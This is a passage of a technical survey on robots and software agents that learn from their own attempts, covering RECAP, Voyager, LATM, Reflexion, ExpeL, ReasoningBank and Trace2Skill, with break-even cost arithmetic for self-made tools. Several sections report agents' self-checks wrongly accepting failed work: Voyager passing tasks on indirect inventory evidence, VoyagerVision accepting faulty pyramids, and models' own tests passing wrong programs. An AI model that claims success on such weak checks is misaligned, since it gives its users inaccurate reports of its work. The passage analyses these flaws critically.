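RoboCat learns by imitating its training data, which includes its own attempts. In *π\*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) write that a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations. Their model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements. Their training method, RECAP, lets the model learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

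During deployment, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over the controls to correct a mistake. Every step subtracts 1 point, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the points still to come, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action is the reward over the next N steps, plus V afterwards, minus V before. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps when a robot picks up a sleeve, and 50 steps later it predicts 20 more. The advantage is then −50 − 20 + 100 = +30. If the shirt slips and the network instead predicts 80 more, the advantage is −30.

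RECAP then labels each action in the training data positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. It always labels human corrections positive. The model trains on all the labeled data, and when the robot is working, the scaffold prompts the model for positive actions. Each round restarts from the original pretrained model, because Amin and colleagues found that this avoided drift over several rounds.

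Four robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts, collecting 300 attempts per round without human corrections. Two rounds raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Output fell after the first round and doubled after the second. On espresso making and a more varied laundry task, the data from the robots more than doubled output and roughly halved failures. The method can also remove a specific fault. One test required a shirt's collar to face up and began from a position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the success rate reached 97%.

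Collecting a batch, retraining and redeploying is slow, and the paper's main results come from models specialised for one task. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep updating one model while 16 two-armed robots work on eight tasks, from restocking groceries to making tea. The model reached an average success rate of 95%, usually after a few hours of robot time. The same action can succeed on one robot and fail on another. Averaging these outcomes can hide a rare success that the robots could repeat, so the system estimates the whole range of likely results. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence also announced a faster way to train during operation, which needs only a few hours of data for precise tasks.

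*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends this to 96 robots. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end and finds the ten successful attempts, from any robot, that contain the most similar stretch. The model then trains more often on what the robots did at that point in the successful attempts, and it never imitates the failed actions. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 95 of 120 trials (79.2%) to 118 of 120 (98.3%). People supplied demonstrations and corrections only for the starting model, but they still labelled every outcome.

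### Robot skills kept outside the weights

*Uni-Skill* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a repository of examples, whereas the fleet systems store what they learn in weights. It cuts 350 hours of robot video into more than 10,000 clips and files them under 1,659 skill descriptions, using a catalogue of English verbs grouped by meaning. A planning model starts with basic functions for grasping and placing. If a task such as folding a cloth needs more, the model writes a description of the missing skill and looks up similar clips. A second model plots a new path through the current scene, using the path of the robot's hand in a clip as a guide.

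On ten simulated tasks outside the basic functions, Uni-Skill succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 10% for MOKA, an earlier method that also plots paths on images. On eight tasks with a real arm, with ten trials per task, Uni-Skill succeeded 73% of the time and MOKA 39%. Some failures came from mistaking one handle for another or moving forward instead of down. The system can show the planning model a failed attempt and ask for a new path, which raised success on two tasks by 12%. This corrects the current attempt, but Xie and colleagues don't describe a way to revise or remove a repository entry that keeps producing bad paths.

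In *EmbodiSkill*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that revises its skills, which are written instructions for household tasks. They observe that a failed attempt doesn't always mean the instructions were wrong. A reviewing model reads each trajectory alongside the current skill. After a success, it can propose a new step or an improvement to an existing one. After a failure, it judges whether the skill was defective or the agent ignored correct instructions. In the first case the skill's main text is changed, and in the second the main text stays the same and a reminder to follow the instructions is added to an appendix.

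The main test was ALFWorld, a household simulator, with 3,553 training tasks and 134 held-out tasks. A frozen Qwen3.5-27B model completed 61.2% of the held-out tasks without a skill and 73.1% with an initial skill written by GPT-5.2. Revising the skill without separating the two kinds of failure raised the completion rate to 78.4%, and EmbodiSkill raised it to 93.3%. Ju and colleagues report that this last result is a 31.58% relative improvement over GPT-5.2 without a skill, or 22.4 percentage points.

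The benefit of separating failures depended heavily on the reviewing model. It added 14.9 points with GPT-5.2, or 20 more of the 134 tasks, but only 1.5 points, or two tasks, with Gemini-3-flash and the same Qwen model. The 93.3% also seems to be the highest score from ten rounds of revision measured on the held-out tasks, which would make it a slight overestimate. In two simulators where the agent works from images, the best result was 52.3% for handling objects, up from 34.7%, and 61.3% for navigation, up from 46.3%. None of these tests used a real robot, whose gripper may slip even when the instructions are sound and the agent follows them. EmbodiSkill has no category for that kind of failure.

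### Why physical skills accumulate slowly

A builder can test the credit-note skill on thousands of old invoices at once by running as many copies of the software as the budget allows, but a robot has to fold each shirt in real time. One round of box assembly in RECAP took 960 attempts, which would total 160 robot-hours if each had run to the ten-minute limit used in the tests. More robots shorten the wait but cost money and need people around them. The shortage of trials also makes weak results more common. Uni-Skill had only ten trials per real task, so one success more or less changes the score by ten percentage points.

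Learning by trial and error requires resetting the environment between attempts. A program can restore a web page or database to its earlier state, but a person has to crumple the shirt again, refill the coffee beans and pick up whatever the robot dropped. Amin and colleagues list resets among the reasons their system isn't fully autonomous. BOSS and LRLL avoid most of this work by practising in simulators, but they risk learning something that works only there.

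A robot's skill can also get worse without anyone editing it, because grippers wear smooth, joints loosen and people knock cameras. In the 96-robot run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once per robot every 35 hours if all of them ran continuously. Faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time, because the rest of the fleet kept collecting data while one robot restarted.

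Judging a robot's success is harder than judging DreamCoder's on text-editing problems, where the right answer was known. A shirt can be folded but crooked, for example. Amin and colleagues had people rate several aspects of each attempt's quality, then combined the ratings into one label. A label also arrives late and gives little information about what went wrong. *Learning from Fleet Experience* leaves the last third of a second out of each query because the final images may show the robot still moving after the task has failed. A wrong label can do lasting harm because the system would then treat the bad movements as examples to imitate.

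Differences between robots' bodies limit how well they can share skills. A policy that outputs joint positions for one arm won't work on an arm with different joints, whereas an instruction such as "check that the drawer is open" works for any robot that can carry it out. The problem looks manageable within a single fleet, since the 96-robot study ran its final tests on two robots that had supplied no training data. Human video is harder to use. When Xie and colleagues built their repository from it, success on the ten simulated tasks fell from 41% to 29%, which they attribute to blurred frames and the lack of recorded movements. More encouragingly, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a new robot folded laundry although the company had no laundry data from that machine.

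## Minecraft skill libraries and tools that agents write for themselves

Minecraft lacks most of the obstacles that slow robots down. A program can restart the game world any number of times, nothing wears out, and the software can report exactly what the player is carrying. The game is set in a world of blocks and has no fixed goal or story. Players usually start by cutting wood, make a wooden pickaxe to dig stone, make a stone pickaxe to dig iron, and work up to diamond tools. Each stage depends on the one before, which suits an agent that builds new skills out of old ones.

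*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that stores its skills in a library of short JavaScript functions. The agent runs on GPT-4 as a frozen model, so everything it learns goes into that library. No person tells it what to do next or whether it has succeeded.

### How Voyager chooses, writes and stores a skill

GPT-4 proposes the tasks. Its prompt sets the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible, and describes the player's situation and the tasks completed and failed so far. GPT-4 replies with one short task, such as mining a certain number of blocks, that should be new but not too hard. Early prompts contain little beyond a few basic items, equipment, position and nearby blocks. The prompt also includes nearby creatures after five completed tasks, and health, hunger and time of day after fifteen. From then on, the cheaper GPT-3.5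 also adds background by asking and answering its own questions about the game. The prompt rules out building and planting because Voyager cannot see the screen and would struggle to check the results.

Voyager uses a second prompt to ask GPT-4 for a function that performs the task. The prompt includes basic game commands, the five stored skills that look most relevant, and any code from the previous round. Voyager runs the function in the game and collects feedback from the game commands, such as a message that making a stick requires two more planks, and from the program's error messages. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a function to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. After receiving an error message with the item's name, it rewrote the function to craft a wooden axe.

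Code can run without errors and still not do the job, so a third GPT-4 prompt checks the outcome. Given the task and the player's state afterwards, GPT-4 returns a verdict and, if the task failed, advice for the next round. Voyager saves the function if the verdict is success. After four failed rounds it moves on to another task, though it may come back to the failed one later. The verdict often rests on indirect evidence. In one of the prompt's examples, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the player has killed a zombie, but a player who was already carrying some would pass without killing one. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite error when the check didn't recognise a spider's string as a sign that the player had beaten the spider.

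To store a skill, GPT-3.5 describes the function in at most six sentences. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 suggests a rough solution, and Voyager retrieves the five skills whose descriptions are closest to that suggestion and the latest game feedback. In a test of 309 retrievals, the right skill came first 80.2% of the time and was among the first five 96.5% of the time. The main experiments lasted 160 rounds, so they could produce at most 160 skills. Retrieval from a much larger library is harder, as a later section explains.

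### A pickaxe inside a larger skill

The examples in Voyager's prompts cover each step in developing and storing a skill for crafting a wooden pickaxe. After the first attempt, the player has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The check returns a failure, with advice to use three planks and two sticks to craft one. GPT-4 revises the code, and once a pickaxe appears in the inventory, Voyager stores the function as craftWoodenPickaxe.

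A later task calls for cobblestone, which the player can't collect by hand. Voyager retrieves the pickaxe skill, and GPT-4 writes a new function, mineCobblestone, that checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and calls craftWoodenPickaxe if there is none. The function then equips the pickaxe, explores for up to 60 seconds to find stone within 32 blocks, and mines eight blocks. Like the options in the previous section, each function covers many individual moves and has its own stopping point.

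The next skill can call mineCobblestone without mentioning pickaxes. Furnaces are made from cobblestone too, and one function in Voyager's published library smelts five pieces of raw iron, first calling craftFurnace if the player has no furnace. GPT-4 can therefore write the code for an advanced task in a few lines.

A fault in an early skill also affects everything built on it. The published function craftWoodenPlanks looks for a log in the inventory and mines one if there is none. It doesn't check the inventory again after mining to identify the type of wood, so the next line tries to craft an item with no name and stops with an error. The function works only if the player already has a log, which was presumably the case when it passed Voyager's check. Like ASI's check, Voyager's covers only the task that produced the function, so other branches of the code go untested.

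The prompt instructs GPT-4 to write generic, reusable functions, but many of the published skills are narrow, such as mining exactly ten blocks of one type of stone, catching five fish or smelting five pieces of iron. A function that took the quantity as an input would cover more tasks with less code.

### How much the library contributed

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods they adapted to Minecraft. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds written reflection on failures, and AutoGPT divides a goal into smaller ones. Each agent had three runs of 160 rounds. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best alternative. AutoGPT found between 11 and 25 per run, while ReAct and Reflexion never found more than five.

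The table gives the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each material.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, but its skill library contributed almost nothing to that speed. Without the library, Voyager still needed only seven rounds to reach wooden tools, and it reached stone tools slightly faster. The library seems to help from iron tools onwards, when Voyager has earlier skills worth reusing. The evidence for this is weak, because the iron results varied by 7 to 11 rounds between runs and only one run reached diamond tools.

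Other parts of the system had larger effects on the number of items found. Replacing GPT-4's proposed tasks with tasks in a random order cut the number by 93%, since many tasks came up before the agent could do them. A hand-written list of tasks also did worse than GPT-4's proposals, but it had only ten steps and led straight to a diamond, so it was poorly suited to collecting a variety of items. Removing the self-check cut the number of items by 73%. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. Without the library, progress levelled off in the later rounds.

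A test in a new world gives better evidence that the library helps. Wang and colleagues emptied the inventory, started a fresh world and set Voyager four tasks it had not done before: obtaining a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 rounds per attempt. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and took about 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and took about 30, so the library cut the number of rounds by roughly a third but made little difference to the success rate. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in four of the 12 with Voyager's library, which suggests that the stored functions can help an agent with a different design.

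### What the game interface and GPT-4 already supplied

Voyager controls its Minecraft player through Mineflayer, a programming library with commands for finding a path, attacking a creature or using an object, rather than with a screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. Wang and colleagues added more commands, including one that finds and collects a given type of block within 32 blocks, and others that craft or smelt an item by name. A skill such as mineCobblestone arranges these commands in a useful order, and the commands handle the hard work of seeing, aiming and walking. The game was also made easier because a player who died came back nearby with the same inventory. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager directly with agents that play from the screen.

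GPT-4 had also learned a lot about Minecraft from its training data, so it could propose iron after stone and recall most recipes without trying them. Voyager can consult a Minecraft wiki, but Wang and colleagues found this optional because even GPT-3.5 had good knowledge of the game. Some of GPT-4's knowledge was wrong, and it proposed copper swords, which don't exist, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The game's feedback corrected these errors, but in many other cases the agent was turning knowledge it already had into working code. The invoice company's agent would have less prior knowledge to draw on, since no public wiki describes how one paper supplier issues its credit notes.

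### Agents that see the screen

In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) gave Voyager screenshots so that it could attempt the building tasks the original had to avoid. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and placed a virtual camera at the player's head. They added the camera's picture to the prompts for proposing tasks, writing code and checking results. The agent still acted by writing code for Mineflayer.

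They tested it on five structures, with ten attempts at each. Half the attempts took place in flat worlds and half in ordinary terrain.

| Structure | Real successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Pole | 7 |
| Stairs | 6 |
| Wall | 2 |
| Pyramid | 2 |
| Portal | 1 |

The agent succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts on flat ground and 6 of 25 on other terrain, where it often failed because it couldn't find a level place to build. Its own check counted 20 successes instead of 18 because it accepted two faulty pyramids. In normal operation, the agent adds code that passes this check to its library, so at that rate about one in ten stored building skills would be faulty. When Smyth and Suglia let the agent choose its own projects, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds.

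Changing the model unexpectedly made the agent worse. With minimal changes to the prompts, GPT-4o took 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe, compared with 6 for the original Voyager, and 19 rounds instead of 11 for a stone one. It made an iron pickaxe within 30 rounds in two runs out of three, while the original did so every time. Adding screenshots changed little. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the prompts suited GPT-4 better, but they did not test prompts written for GPT-4o. With three runs per version, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

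*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that receives video of the screen and outputs key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements, as a human player would, instead of game commands. The team finetuned a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, mainly on recordings of people playing, with instructions attached to the matching stretches of play. A stronger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of examples. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic test, such as whether a certain message appears on the screen.

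SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor on the games it had trained on, and came close to human players. It was nearly level with them at interacting with objects but further behind at combat and gathering resources. The human players faced the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better when there were no limits. The team also tested the agent on games outside its training, including ASKA, a Viking survival game released in an early version in 2024. They chose ASKA partly because it was recent enough to be unfamiliar to Gemini too.

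SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets tasks, the agent attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the attempts, much as Voyager prompts a language model to propose tasks and check results. SIMA 2 then trains on its own experience, so the new skills end up in its weights. This suits movements that are hard to write as code, such as steering around a rock, but skills stored in weights are hard to inspect or delete.

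### A strong model makes the tool and a cheap one uses it

Agents can also write functions for office tasks, much as they do in Minecraft. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called LATM, in which a strong, expensive model writes a function once for each type of task and a cheaper model uses it from then on.

The strong model, GPT-4, receives three solved examples of a task and writes a Python function that should handle any task of that type. If the code fails to run, GPT-4 uses the error message to try again, up to three times. It then turns three more solved examples into function calls and compares the results with the known answers. It may correct the calls at this stage, but not the function. If the tests pass, the system packages the function with these sample calls. The cheap model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, uses the package to translate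 each new question into a call, which Python runs. For a puzzle about the order of five objects, GPT-4 wrote a function that tries every possible order, so GPT-3.5 Turbo only has to turn the clues into conditions.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on six types of task, with 240 questions of each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo with the tool | GPT-4 alone |
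|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering objects from clues | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing brackets correctly | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Remainder problems | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling meetings | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

With a tool, the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 alone on four tasks and almost equalled it on a fifth. It lost on the ordering puzzles, which are hard partly because the clues must be translated, and a function can't correct a wrong translation. The gains came from the code, not just from seeing a stronger model's work. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received GPT-4's written reasoning as an example instead of a function, it scored only 36.8% on the ordering puzzles and 63.2% on the swapped objects. All these tasks have exact answers that a short program can compute, which is where the method works best.

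Models are less reliable at making the tool than at using it. GPT-4 produced a valid function in 25 of 30 trials and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 15 of 30. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed every time on three of the six tasks, usually because its function worked on the examples but not on the general problem. Error messages from the testing stage helped a model correct its mistakes in only two of the 60 trials, so the tests mainly filtered out bad tools and supplied the sample calls.

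When different tasks arrive mixed together, a third model decides whether an existing tool fits. It chose the right tool about 95% of the time, but it had only six to choose from. If no tool fits, the strong model or a person answers the question, and the system saves the question until there are enough similar ones to make a new tool. Cai and colleagues left repairing existing tools to future work.

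CREATOR works on one problem at a time and separates the general method from the particular numbers. According to the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), it has four phases: the model writes a tool, decides how to apply it, runs the code and reflects on any errors. Its test set contains 2,000 problems that existing tools and code packages don't solve well. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that ChatGPT scored up to 75.5% on them when given hints about what tool to make. The score therefore partly reflects help that a deployed agent wouldn't have.

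CRAFT instead starts with code that GPT-4 has written for particular tasks, rewrites it as more general functions, and retrieves suitable ones for later problems. For the invoice company, a script that adds up the March payments to one paper supplier would become a function that takes any supplier and any month. TroVE also regularly removes functions that its solutions rarely use. Without this trimming, such a library collects near-duplicates that make the right function harder to find.

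### When a tool pays for itself

Making a tool costs money up front and saves some on each use. If M is the cost of making it and s is the saving per use, the tool pays for itself once the number of uses n satisfies

n > M / s.

Suppose a strong model costs 15p per question and a cheap model with a tool costs 1p. This is close to the price ratio in 2023, when GPT-4 cost over 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each use of the tool saves 14p. If one attempt at making a tool takes six calls to the strong model, it costs 90p, so a tool that works first time pays for itself on the seventh use.

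Failed attempts add to the cost of each success. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is 1 divided by that chance. GPT-4 succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, so it would need 1.2 attempts on average. That brings the cost to 108p and raises the break-even point to eight uses. The web agent ASI had a much stricter check, and its pass rate was 15.6%. At that rate and the same prices, a success would cost 577p and take 42 uses to break even.

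A builder may also spend money on jobs that never yield a tool. Say the company tries ten types of job. Six yield a working tool after an average of 1.2 attempts each, and the company gives up on the other four after three failed attempts each. The 19.2 attempts cost £17.28, so the six tools need 124 uses between them to break even, or about 21 each. Counting only the attempts on the six successful jobs would give eight uses each.

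General price cuts barely affect these results. If an attempt takes k calls to the strong model and the cheap model costs a fraction r of the strong one's price, the break-even number is

n = k / (p(1 − r)).

The strong model's price cancels out of the formula, because a lower price reduces both the cost of making the tool and the saving from using it. The ratio of the cheap model's price to the strong model's, r, still matters. With r at one fifteenth, six calls and GPT-4's success rate, the formula gives eight uses, as before. If the cheap model costs half as much as the strong one, the result is 15 uses.

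The cost of human time doesn't cancel out in this way. If someone paid £40 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing the function, the review adds £6.67 and raises the break-even point from eight uses to 56. As models become cheaper, review makes up a larger share of the cost, and a tool has to be used more times to recover it.

Errors can matter more than any of these costs. On the ordering puzzles, the cheap model with its tool was wrong 9.1 percentage points more often than GPT-4 alone. The saving disappears once an error costs more than about £1.54 to put right. At £2, the extra errors cost 18.2p per use, so the tool never pays for itself. For sorting words, the tool reduced errors by 7.4 percentage points, so at £2 per error the saving would double and the tool would break even after four uses. A builder therefore needs to measure accuracy with and without the tool before working out the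 savings.

### Tools written in the middle of a task

LATM makes its tools before the cheap model starts work, but Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2025, writes its tools while it is fixing a bug. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classes these tools as changes to the agent because they alter how it does the rest of the job, whereas the repair changes only the program being fixed. For example, an agent that has to inspect hundreds of log files might write a small program to extract the relevant lines, then run it after every attempted repair. This can save more work than writing the tool takes, even within a single task.

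An agent that makes a change early can use fresh evidence from the current task, but there may not be much of it. The log program only has to work on the logs the agent currently has, and a mistake in it could hide the lines that explain the fault. Zhou and colleagues point out that waiting allows wider testing but delays the benefit. They also recommend comparing the changed agent with an unchanged one on held-out tasks, since a higher score might otherwise come from the extra model calls used to write the tool. A benchmark that resets the agent after every issue can't show whether keeping the tools would help with the next one.

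Alita, a general-purpose agent from 2025, also creates tools when a task calls for them, but it packages them so that they can be reused in later tasks. To turn a working script into a stored tool, an agent still has to replace the task-specific details with inputs, test the result on other examples and describe it well enough for retrieval.

That extra work is often not worthwhile. If the invoice company buys a competitor and has to merge two supplier lists, the agent should write a script, check the merged list and discard the code. The same applies to a monthly job whose file format changes twice a year, since a tool that needs eight uses to break even would stop working after about six. The agent should also wait if it has too few examples. LATM needs six solved cases to write and test a function, so when a job has come up only twice, the agent has no good way to check whether the function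 is general.

The bank's payment file, by contrast, arrives every day, so a stored tool for processing it soon saves more work than it took to build. However, self-made tools can contain security flaws, which a later section covers. A simple policy is to keep each script with the trajectory of the task it served, and generalise and test it only when similar jobs have come up often enough to supply test cases.

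## Turning past episodes into written lessons

Saving a script preserves a method that worked, but much of what an agent could learn from an episode is closer to advice, such as a reminder about a check it skipped or a message it misread. A model can read the trajectory and write that advice down. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) did this for an agent that had just failed a task and was about to retry it.

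### Retrying with a diagnosis

In Reflexion, a language model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call turns the trajectory and score into a short diagnosis of what went wrong. The scaffold then resets the environment and restarts the agent with the diagnosis in its context, keeping at most the last three diagnoses. The evaluator depends on the task. For question answering, it compares the reply with the correct answer, and for programming, it runs up to six tests that the model wrote. In the household simulator ALFWorld, a simple rule ends the attempt if the agent keeps repeating an action with the same result or takes more than 30 actions.

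With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. The same agent without diagnoses also improved by retrying, but stopped improving after about six rounds. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4's score in Python rose from 80% to 91%. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a written diagnosis added eight percentage points more than putting the last trajectory into the context. The method failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving. It also did not help a small open model, StarChat-beta, which scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it.

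The ALFWorld figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and each diagnosis is used only for the task that produced it. Retrying with a diagnosis is useful when an agent can safely try again, as with a draft report, but not when it has already sent a payment to the wrong supplier. To do better on new tasks, an agent needs lessons that still apply when the details change.

### How general a lesson should be

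One trajectory that Shinn and colleagues published shows how hard it is to find the right level. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a room with two desks, several drawers and some shelves.

1. The agent searches the drawers without finding a mug.
2. It goes to desk 1, which holds a mug and a desk lamp, and takes only the mug.
3. It goes to desk 2 to look for a lamp. There is none, but the agent's reasoning records that it has found one.
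4. It tries twice to switch on the lamp, and nothing happens.

The table gives three lessons that a model could draw from this failure, written here as illustrations.

| Lesson | On a retry in the same room | In a different room |
|---|---|---|
| The desk lamp is on desk 1. | Solves the problem | Useless, and misleading if that desk has no lamp |
| Plan more carefully before acting. | Changes little | Changes little |
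| At each place, compare the listed objects with everything the task still needs, and use only objects on the list. | Prevents both mistakes | Prevents both mistakes |

The most specific lesson works best for a retry, so a system tested only on retries has no reason to write the general one.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns rules for use on new tasks. The agent practises on training tasks and uses Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. This produces pairs of failed and successful trajectories for the same task, as well as successes on different tasks. GPT-4 reads one pair, or one group of successes, alongside the current list of rules. It can then add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with a score of 2. Upvotes and edits add a point, downvotes subtract one, and the scaffold deletes a rule whose score reaches 0.

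For each new task, the agent gets the whole list of rules, plus the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks, and has one attempt. With GPT-3.5 as the acting model, success rose from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld and from 28% to 39% on the Wikipedia questions. Reflexion reached 54% and 40%, but only after three retries. One learned rule was to consider what an item is normally used for when searching for it. With that rule in its context, the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners first, instead of in drawers and cabinets.

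Rules alone had a higher success rate than trajectories alone on the Wikipedia questions (36% versus 31%), but a lower one on ALFWorld (50% versus 55%), which accepts only certain commands. Rules were also easier to transfer to another kind of task. After GPT-4 used a few examples from a fact-checking benchmark to adapt the Wikipedia rules to it, success there rose from 63% to 70%.

### Writing lessons on the job

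ExpeL learns in a separate practice phase, on tasks with a reliable signal of success. A deployed agent usually has neither a practice phase nor such a signal. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns from a stream of tasks, seeing each one once and without the correct answer. After every task, the model that did the work judges whether it succeeded and, in either case, writes up to three lessons. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence summary and a few sentences of content. The scaffold adds the lessons to the store without deleting or merging anything.

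For each new task, the scaffold finds the past task with the most similar request and puts its lessons in the system prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to discuss at each step whether to use them, so the agent can ignore a lesson that doesn't fit. On WebArena's simulated websites, excluding the map site, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 40.5% of tasks without memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successful episodes, reached 44.1%. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software faults, ReasoningBank raised the same model's success rate from 34.2% to 38.8%.

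Failures contributed part of this gain. On the shopping site, the agent scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Giving failed episodes to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because the agent repeated routines copied from failed attempts. A failure is useful as a warning, so the system has to identify failed episodes and store them differently from successes. Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts to draw lessons. This raised the WebArena score to 51.8% but required several times as many model calls.

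Products differ in what triggers a lesson. Anthropic's "dreaming" runs on a schedule, while users of Letta's coding agent, Letta Code, type a command after a session. In Letta Code, a model then reviews the trajectory, checking whether the agent solved the task and whether each step was justified. The agent turns the review into a skill that lists possible approaches, common pitfalls and ways to check the result. It saves the skill as a text file, which a team can keep under version control with its code.

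A feature like this shows that an agent can store lessons, but not that the lessons help. Zhou and colleagues call a coding agent self-evolving only if it also later uses what it has stored and does better than a version without that material.

### Merging many lessons into one skill

In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that many systems that learn while they work, including Memento-Skills (2026), have two weaknesses. Lessons can end up scattered across a large store, and if the system edits a shared skill after each episode, the result depends on the order of the episodes. *Trace2Skill* collects all the trajectories before writing any lessons.

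A frozen model first attempts a set of tasks with an existing skill, and a test marks each result right or wrong. Many copies of the model then each read one trajectory and propose an edit to the skill. For a success, the copy reads the trajectory once and looks for habits worth keeping. For a failure, it can open the files the agent produced, compare them with the correct answer and try out a fix. If it can't establish the cause, it proposes nothing. The system merges the edits in groups of up to 32 until one remains, and the merging prompt tells the model to favour changes that several trajectories support. Rarer points go into separate reference files. The result is an ordinary SKILL.md folder, so the agent doesn't have to search through individual lessons.

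In the spreadsheet experiment, 55% of the 323 proposed edits supported the advice to recalculate formulas after writing them and then reopen the file to check the values. Another 16% concerned safe changes to a sheet's structure, such as deleting rows from the bottom up so that a deletion doesn't renumber the rows still to be deleted. Both pieces of advice are specific and apply to most spreadsheets.

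Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, passed 27.7% of 200 held-out spreadsheet tasks without a skill and 48.3% with Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill. After Trace2Skill revised that skill, the model passed 69.8%. When Trace2Skill started instead from a weak draft the model had written from general knowledge, the score rose from 26.2% to 40.2%, still below the unrevised official skill. The gains varied considerably between runs. For the revised official skill, the standard deviation over three runs was 9.5 points.

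Ni and colleagues also gave ReasoningBank the same trajectories, and it reached 56.0%. On questions about scanned documents the two methods were much closer, at 92.5% for Trace2Skill and 90.9% for ReasoningBank. The comparison used a fixed set of past episodes, which somewhat favours Trace2Skill because ReasoningBank is designed to keep learning as new tasks arrive. Using only the failures, merging everything at once took about 3 minutes and led to a score of 65.8%, while editing the skill after each trajectory took about an hour and led to 61.8%.

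### Can a model diagnose its own failures?

All these methods rely on a model to explain what went wrong, often the same model that made the mistake. A model that missed an error while working may miss it again afterwards. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models can become less accurate when they try to correct themselves without outside evidence (cited in Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce*).

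Reflexion's own experiments support this objection. Shinn and colleagues translated 50 hard HumanEval problems into Rust and removed parts of the method in turn. The table shows GPT-4's success rate.

| | No written diagnosis | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests written by the model | 60% | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't determine when its program was already correct, and it kept making harmful edits. Poor tests also hurt performance. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, three points below GPT-4 alone.

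Unsupported diagnoses can also make lessons for later tasks worse. When Zhao and colleagues added Reflexion's diagnoses to the material from which GPT-4 wrote its rules, success on the Wikipedia questions fell from 39% to 29%, close to the 28% of an agent with no rules. They suspect that some of the diagnoses were invented. Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one seems to have given GPT-4 better evidence than the agent's account of its failure.

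Ni and colleagues compared two versions of a model on diagnosing 33 failed spreadsheet episodes. One version had only the log of the episode, while the other could inspect the files and test fixes. Their diagnoses clearly differed on the cause or the remedy in 18 cases (54.5%) and strongly agreed in four. When the log contained a parsing error, the log-only version attributed the failure to it 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the other version. In one case, the log-only version gave three causes for a failure although the output file was correct.

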